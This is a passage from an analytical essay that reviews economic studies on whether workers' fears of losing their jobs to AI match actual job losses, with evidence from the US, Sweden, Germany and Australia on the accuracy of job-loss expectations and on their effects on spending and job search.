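In the same paper's survey, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk of losing their job to AI within two years at 21%, against 16% in less exposed ones. If the two groups differ by about ten points in predicted adoption, the central estimate allows for roughly half of this five-point gap, and the upper limit for more than all of it. So the analysis rules out a doubling of unemployment risk in exposed occupations, but workers in those occupations could still be right to see themselves as somewhat more at risk than others.

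The regression also can't test the average fear of 20%, because it shows only how much worse one occupation did than another. If AI had eliminated the same share of jobs in every occupation, the month term would absorb the whole loss and β would be zero. That is an extreme case, but exposed firms may well cut staff in occupations with low scores too, for example by closing a whole department.

Timing is a bigger problem. The researchers first asked AI users about losing their jobs in spring 2025, and did not ask all workers until March 2026. The question covers the next two years, so the earliest forecasts run until spring 2027 and the latest until 2028. The unemployment data stop in November 2025 and the postings data in February 2025, before any of the forecast periods had ended. The data don't cover any of the period that workers were asked about in March 2026.

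The main estimate also averages over the whole period after ChatGPT's release. If AI had begun to displace workers only in the last 12 of the 36 months, an average rise of 0.14 points would mean a rise of 0.42 points in that year. Hartley and colleagues partly address this by plotting the quarterly gap in separations between more and less exposed occupations, which stays small throughout. But they say they can't tell whether workers are correctly predicting future displacement or misreading what they see AI do.

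### A hiring slowdown that workers can see

Other studies mostly agree that AI hasn't caused a broad fall in job adverts. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found little sign of a separate decline in adverts for occupations exposed to AI. It used Lightcast data, as Hartley and colleagues did, so it isn't an independent check on their result.

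Sweden offers a better test, because its central bank first raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used that gap to study 4.6 million adverts from the country's largest recruitment platform. ChatGPT couldn't have caused a fall in postings that began with the rate rises. The broad decline in postings since 2022 lined up with interest rates. After generative AI arrived, the age mix within Swedish employers shifted, but without an accompanying fall in total demand for labour.

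Even when workers' fear of AI follows a hiring freeze, AI may not have caused the freeze. Employees can see that their firm has stopped hiring, but they usually can't see why. If a firm buys AI and freezes hiring in the same year, its staff may connect the two and report a fear of AI, even if the firm stopped hiring because of borrowing costs.

A hiring freeze can also frighten workers without making dismissal more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) report that since language models appeared, the rates at which Americans find and switch jobs have fallen more for those with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. Workers who doubt they could find another job have more to lose from dismissal, so their worry should rise even if their estimate of the risk doesn't. Survey researchers could detect this by asking about both, but most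 surveys measure only one.

Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the fall in junior employment at AI-adopting firms to slower hiring, and the fall began about two quarters after a firm advertised for an AI specialist. If fear rose at those firms in the first six months, it would be hard to explain as a reaction to slower hiring, but fear that rose a year later could be such a reaction. Their data don't include a survey of employees, so they can't show whether or when fear rose.

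### German workers after 2015

*Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023) tracks individual workers in Germany for much longer. It uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households since 1984. The sample covers about 16,000 people between 2000 and 2020. Respondents said whether they were not at all, somewhat or very concerned about their job security.

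In 2020, the panel asked employees how often they worked with automatic systems that handle speech, images, text or other information, without calling them AI. The researchers classed an occupation as exposed if its use of such systems was above the median. They assigned each person the exposure of their first recorded occupation, so a bookkeeper in 1998 who later retrained as a nurse still counts as a bookkeeper. This keeps moves out of threatened occupations from distorting the comparison.

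They then compared exposed and unexposed workers before and after 2015, when German firms began adopting AI in larger numbers. On a scale from 1 to 3, worry about job security rose by 0.028 more among exposed workers, with a standard error of 0.014. That is about 0.04 standard deviations, and the plausible range extends almost to zero. The share who were very concerned rose by 1.9 percentage points relative to unexposed workers, compared with an overall average of 13.3%. The effect on the 1-to-3 scale was concentrated among men (0.054) and was close to zero among women (0.005). It was also larger in the former East Germany (0.055) than in the West (0.022).

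The two groups' worries moved together before 2015, which supports the comparison. However, the formal test checks only whether the yearly gaps between the groups add up to zero, so positive and negative gaps could cancel out. The result is also relative, so exposed workers may have become less worried over these years if the others' worries fell faster.

If the result is right, worry rose before most employers used AI. Only about 2% of German firms used AI before 2016, 6% in 2019 and 10% in 2021. Suppose one exposed worker in ten had an employer that used AI, and only those workers became more worried. Their worry would have to rise by 0.28 each, or 0.4 standard deviations, to produce the average increase, which is a large change for a standing worry. Firms that use AI tend to be big, so the share may be closer to one worker in four, and each of them would need a rise of 0.11. That is possible,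 but some of the worry probably came from other sources, such as public discussion of automation or other digital technology that reached the same occupations.

Giuntella and colleagues didn't test whether the more worried workers later lost their jobs, but they cite research that found no fall in employment or wages. On that evidence, German workers' concern rose well before any measurable harm to their jobs. But in 2015 workers can't have foreseen harm from ChatGPT, so it's hard to call the early rise a forecast of what is happening now.

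These figures come from the working paper and are provisional. Where they differ from the journal version published in 2025, the journal version takes precedence. The finding most likely to change is one that depends on how the researchers defined exposure. They list their use of workers' own reports as the study's first limitation. They measured exposure in 2020, at the end of the period, so if employers introduced AI because an occupation was already in difficulty, that occupation would look exposed from the start. The sample includes only people who were working before 2000, so it can't show how younger workers felt.

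### Fear and hiring cuts at large American firms

Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* (2026) summarises a study in which Wei Cai, Philip Berger, Lin Qiu and Cindy Xinyi Shen examined both employers and employees at the same firms. They used Glassdoor reviews and job adverts from more than 60,000 employers' websites to follow companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American listed firms, before and after ChatGPT's release.

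Weekly job postings fell by as much as 18.9% at the firms most exposed to generative AI, comparable to the drop during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the decline was in lower-level office jobs such as administrators and junior analysts, while demand rose for senior technical and managerial staff. In reviews of the same firms, employees rated the chief executive and the firm's prospects lower and complained more about job insecurity and managers' lack of openness.

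So fear and a hiring cut went together, as they would if employees had reacted to a freeze. But the summary dates both only to the period after ChatGPT's release. If postings fell in spring 2023 and the complaints began in autumn 2024, the average changes over that period would look the same as if the complaints had come first. The order could be checked in the data, since the postings are weekly and Glassdoor dates its reviews.

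Two details are consistent with employees reacting to the hiring cut. Approval of chief executives fell most sharply among junior employees, whose kind of job was disappearing from the adverts. The complaints about openness also suggest that staff had noticed a change but had not heard a reason for it. But pessimism about the firm's prospects was similar at all levels of seniority, even though demand for senior staff was growing. Senior staff may have been responding to poor trading conditions, which would also cut hiring.

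The 18.9% fall isn't necessarily due to AI. The exposed firms have many white-collar workers, and many such firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Research-intensive firms cut hiring at every level, which fits a general cutback better than software replacing junior analysts. But these firms sought more AI skills at the same time, so AI probably played some part. The study also measures firms' exposure to AI rather than their spending on it.

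Reviews from former employees could also make it hard to tell whether the fear came before the job losses, because people who have just been dismissed may well write that their firm offers no job security. Keum and Wang separated current from former employees in their analysis of Glassdoor data. The same split here would show whether people complained of insecurity while they still had the job.

### Fear that follows other people's layoffs

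News can raise workers' fear at firms where nothing has changed. Chief executives who blame AI for layoffs may be speaking to investors, but employees hear them too (Fortune, 2026). In a worldwide survey by the consulting firm Mercer, the share of employees concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026.

Suppose a software company hired too many people in 2021, dismisses 500 of them and tells investors that AI has made them unnecessary. An accountant at another firm reads about it and thinks she is now more likely to lose her own job. The job losses came before her fear, but they happened at another company, and AI caused neither the layoffs nor any change at her own firm. In a national survey, she would appear to have anticipated job losses from AI.

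Mercer's two figures are two years apart, so they don't show what caused the rise. In that time, AI models improved greatly, far more people began using them at work, and hiring slowed. Any of these could have raised concern along with the headlines.

Monthly layoff counts could help show whether workers' fear comes from the news or from what they see AI do. Employers blamed AI for a record number of job cuts in May 2026 but very few in October, while the technology got no worse over the summer. Fear that comes from the news should have jumped in June and eased by November, while fear that comes from seeing what AI does should have kept rising. The surveys that ask workers specifically about AI run at most quarterly, and several only yearly, which is too seldom to show a rise and fall within a few months.

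## How accurate are workers' expectations of job loss, and what do they change?

Workers' predictions about AI can't be checked yet, but economists have been checking their predictions of ordinary job loss for more than twenty years. In several household surveys, employed people estimate the percentage chance that they will lose their job, and are interviewed again a year or two later. Workers who give higher figures lose their jobs more often, but in most surveys workers overstate the risk, often by a factor of two or more.

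Workers rank their risks accurately if those who report a higher chance of losing their jobs lose them more often than those who report a lower chance. Their estimates are well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the workers who report a 20% chance lose their jobs. Suppose 100 workers put their risk at 10% and another 100 put theirs at 40%, and three of the first group and eight of the second lose their jobs. These workers ranked their risks correctly, but their estimates were poorly calibrated because both groups overestimated their risk.

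### Good ranking, poor calibration

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that workers' stated expectations predicted who would later lose a job. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, analysed 26,640 answers from the same American study of people over 50 and their spouses. Among people with similar jobs, pay and length of service, each extra percentage point in a worker's stated chance of losing their job was associated with about 0.08 percentage points of extra risk. The figure was about 0.07 when Hendren compared the same worker at different times, so the answers reflect more than temperament.

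But a slope of 0.08 implies that a worker who reports a 50% chance of losing their job is only about four percentage points more likely to lose it than a similar worker who reports a 0% chance.

Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, found the same pattern in Germany and Australia. Of the Germans who were certain they would lose their job within two years, 42% did, compared with 5.9% of those who saw no chance of it. Workers who gave the lowest chances of job loss were slightly too optimistic, and the rest were far too pessimistic. The table shows the averages.

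| Workers and period | Average stated risk | Share who lost a job | Stated risk divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Americans, 12 months (Hendren) | 15.7% | 3.1% | 5.1 |
| Germans, 1999–2005, two years (Dickerson and Green) | 21.4% | 9.7% | 2.2 |
| Australians, 2001–2007, 12 months (Dickerson and Green) | 10.1% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Americans, 2024 answers, 12 months (Hartley and colleagues) | 13% | 16% | 0.8 |

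In the last row, Hartley and colleagues compare expectations from the New York Fed's survey with a loss rate from a separate Census Bureau survey. By this measure, workers slightly underestimated their risk. The rows differ partly because the researchers counted different events. Hendren left out people who resigned or retired, while the German figure includes temporary jobs that ended on schedule. Age matters less, since Hendren found a loss rate of 2.8% in a second American survey whose workers averaged 41 years old. So whether workers look pessimistic depends a good deal on which job endings the researcher counts.

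Some of the overstatement comes from the percentage scale. When the true risk is close to zero, a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low. Suppose 100 workers each face a 3% risk. If 80 say 3% and the other 20 say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 12.4%. Dickerson and Green found clusters of answers at 50% in both countries, and in 5.3% of the Australian answers, the chances of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100%.

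Other errors are more persistent. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), most Australian workers overestimate their risk of losing their job year after year, while a minority consistently underestimate it. The average worker's overestimate is larger in downturns and has grown since 2013.

### What a stated 20% means for AI

Hartley and colleagues conclude that the average American's 20% chance of losing a job to AI within two years slightly exceeds the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes. Their own one-year rate of 16% doesn't support this. If every worker faces a 16% risk each year, the share who lose a job at least once in two years is

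1 − (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 29%

so the fear of AI is about two-thirds as large as the actual risk from everything. Real risk is uneven, which lowers the two-year figure because some people lose a job in both years, but it doesn't lower it much. If half of all workers faced a 28% risk each year and half faced 4%, the answer would still be 28%. For the two-year rate to fall just below 20%, a fifth of workers would have to face an 80% risk every year and everyone else none at all. Another version of the paper's abstract calls the two risks "comparable", which is closer but still generous.

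If 20% of workers lost their jobs to AI, independently of the usual losses, the two-year rate of job loss would rise from 29% to about 44%.

The accuracy of workers' past expectations gives only a rough idea of how far to discount their fear. Dividing the 20% by the ratio of expected to actual job loss gives 9% or 10% with the German and Australian ratios, 4% with the ratio for older Americans, and 25% with the 2024 American comparison. Even 4% would mean more than six million American workers losing their jobs in two years, whereas Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs over three and a half years that employers blamed on AI. Either these workers are more pessimistic than workers have been about ordinary job loss, or they expect AI layoffs to rise sharply.

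Asking workers specifically about AI may make their answers more pessimistic. Hartley and colleagues asked people about their own risk from AI, and about the chance that at least one coworker would lose a job to it, but not about job loss from all causes, so respondents never had to fit AI into a total. Someone who would say 13% for all causes together might, if asked about each separately, give 5% each to AI, a recession, a takeover and a quarrel with the boss, which adds up to 20%. A question about AI also gives people a reason they might lose their job, and Dickerson and Green cite research suggesting that worriers are pessimistic because they rehearse the reasons something bad could happen.

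These problems should affect the comparison between workers less than they affect the average, because naming AI raises everyone's answer to some extent. But if Hendren's slope of 0.08 applied to AI, the five-point gap in fear between more and less exposed occupations would correspond to a 0.4-point difference in actual risk over the whole period. Hartley and colleagues could not detect a difference that small with the labour market data they used.

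### A shock that workers had never seen

Workers' past record of predicting job loss covers mostly familiar kinds of job loss. A post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog suggests that workers judge their job security by their employer's profits and growth, trends in their industry and how their superiors treat them. Those signs may mislead workers at a firm that invests in AI, since even a growing insurer with friendly managers may want fewer claims handlers.

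East Germany after reunification in 1990 is the best available example of workers facing an unfamiliar threat, because unemployment had barely existed under the planned economy. Emmler and Fitzenberger (2021), in *Temporary Overpessimism*, report that 49% of East German workers in 1991 thought they would surely or probably lose their job within two years, but only about 31% did. Roughly 27% of all workers expected to lose their job and didn't. By subtraction, about 22% expected to and did, and 9% or 10% lost their job without expecting to.

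About 44% of workers who expected to lose their job did lose it, compared with 19% of those who didn't expect to. Even in these conditions, then, workers who expected to lose their job were more likely to lose it, but on average workers greatly overestimated their risk.

The researchers trace much of workers' overestimate of job loss to how they read their employer's situation. In 1991, 64% expected their firm to shrink over the following year. That expectation made them 41 percentage points more likely to expect to lose their own job, far more than their actual risk increased. By 1999 the link was much weaker, because workers had learned to tell the firm's risk from their own. The share of workers expecting to lose their job was already in line with the share who did by 1996.

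Employees of a firm that buys AI may likewise be right that the firm will need fewer people but overestimate their own risk of losing their jobs, particularly if the firm shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled. The comparison is imperfect because East German workers learned from a shock that was fading, while AI is still improving quickly, so what a worker learned about its abilities in 2024 would have been a poor guide to what it could do in 2026.

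Workers may also be looking too far ahead to predict job loss accurately. Hendren estimates that workers get about 80% of their information about a coming job loss in the final year before it happens, and only about 10% in the year before that. Hartley and colleagues asked about the next two years, and Gallup's workplace survey asks about the next five.

Workers also know little about how their employer's layoff rate compares with others'. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, asked unemployed people in Lower Austria whether their former firm's layoff rate in 2023 had been above or below the median for firms of similar size. Only 52% were right, no better than guessing. Those from the riskiest tenth of firms thought, on average, that their firm had been about typical. The study didn't test whether people can predict their own dismissal, so it doesn't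 contradict Hendren. Someone can sense trouble with a manager without knowing how many people the firm dismisses. But to judge whether an employer's AI investment has made their job riskier, employees would need some idea of how often similar firms lay people off.

### Spending when the job survives

Hartley and colleagues argue that fear of AI matters even if it proves wrong, because workers who fear a layoff change how much they spend. Evidence from layoffs in general gives this claim only limited support. Hendren found that American households spent 2.7% less on food one to two years before the main earner became unemployed, while that person still had a job and their income had not yet fallen. But all of these earners did become unemployed, so the result doesn't show whether people also cut spending over fears that prove wrong.

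Studies find little change in spending when workers expect a job loss that doesn't happen. In *Job loss expectations*, Weissler (2023) used the European Central Bank's survey to follow workers aged 25 to 59 in six euro area countries. Their spending fell after an unexpected job loss but didn't change when an expected one failed to happen. The Australian study found only limited evidence that worry reduced spending among people who kept their jobs. Households cut their spending by 9% in the year they became unemployed, and their grocery spending by 7%. Stephens found little evidence that the drop was smaller for households that had expected the job loss. However, Emmler and Fitzenberger cite several studies in which fearful workers spent less or saved more, so the question remains open.

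The one direct result on AI comes from the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026). Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. The analysis controlled for many other characteristics, including whether people had already been saving less. Economists would expect people who fear losing their income to save more while they have it.

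This doesn't show that fear makes people spend more. Someone who expects to be out of work next year may save a lot now and still expect to save less then. Money trouble could also explain both the worry about AI and the expectation of saving less. In the 2025 wave, being able to afford less than the year before had about twice the effect of worrying about AI. The two waves together probably include fewer than 200 worried workers, and the survey recorded what they planned to save, not what they saved.

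The clearest evidence that people react to job losses that never happen comes from married couples. Hendren found that the spouses of workers who put their risk of job loss above 50% were two percentage points more likely to have started work since the last interview than the spouses of workers who put it at zero. That is a large increase on the usual rate of 3.9%. The relationship was the same when Hendren excluded workers who lost their jobs within the year. The spouse's response was weak when the stated risk was below 50%, and only 10% of people who use AI at work put their risk from AI that high. The sample also consists of older couples, so the finding may not apply to younger workers.

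### Job search and pay

In Lehner and colleagues' experiment, unemployed job seekers who learned about layoff rates at different types of firm changed where they planned to apply. A rise of ten points in the perceived risk of a layoff at a type of firm cut planned applications there by 26%. In a separate set of hypothetical choices, the median participant would give up 2.2% of their pay to work at a firm whose layoff rate in the previous year was one percentage point lower. Because the participants were already looking for work, the results show that fear of layoffs changes where people search, but not whether it prompts them to start.

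Employed people seem to move less readily. In Australia, Dickerson and Green found that a rise of one percentage point in the perceived chance of job loss went with a rise of 0.04 points in the share who left voluntarily. At that rate, a worker whose estimate rose by 20 points would be 0.8 points more likely to leave, compared with an average chance of 17.2%. The nearest figure for AI comes from Makridis, who found that workers who expected technology to eliminate their job were 4.1 points more likely to be looking for another. Looking for a job is much easier than leaving one, so the two results are compatible.

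Fear of losing their jobs may also make workers ask for less pay. Emmler and Fitzenberger cite two studies that found lower wage growth among men who thought they might lose their jobs. The willingness of workers in Austria to trade pay for job security would help explain that.

The AI evidence is harder to interpret. Bracha and colleagues found that 14% of the workers who felt AI had helped them most were inclined to ask for a raise, compared with 1.9% to 6.4% in the other four groups, whether frightened or calm. This fits the simpler explanation that people ask for a raise when they have an achievement to point to. A better test would compare frightened and calm workers who had gained equally from AI.

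Fear of AI has other harms, including lower engagement and higher burnout in Makridis's panel and conflict with coworkers and family in the Korean study. Nearly all the measured effects on household finances, however, come from layoffs in general, and most are small unless a worker thinks job loss is likely or actually loses the job.

### Fear as an early warning

A rise in fear after an AI purchase can show managers what employees have concluded, but not whether layoffs are coming, because managers already know more about their plans than their staff do. If employees are confusing the firm's prospects with their own, as East German workers did, managers could say separately how many posts they will leave unfilled and how many people they will dismiss. Employees could not learn the number of dismissals from a general assurance about the firm's future.

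Governments have more to learn from workers' answers, provided they don't treat the average as a forecast. They should discount a rise in expected job loss more heavily during a recession, because that is when workers overestimate the risk most. A question about the next 12 months should be more useful than one about the next five years. Surveys that ask about job loss from AI should also ask about job loss from all causes, so that analysts can see whether workers think their total risk has risen or now attribute to AI a risk they already expected.

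How useful workers' expectations are as a warning of job loss depends heavily on how common job loss is. Suppose the German government had offered retraining in 1991 to every worker who expected to lose their job. Of every 100 workers in the East, 31 lost their job, and the offer would have reached about 22 of them, along with 27 who kept theirs. Of every 100 in the West, only 4 expected to lose their job and 7 did. Fewer than 40% of those expectations came true, so the offer would have reached at most 1.6 of the 7, missing at least three-quarters of the people who lost their job.
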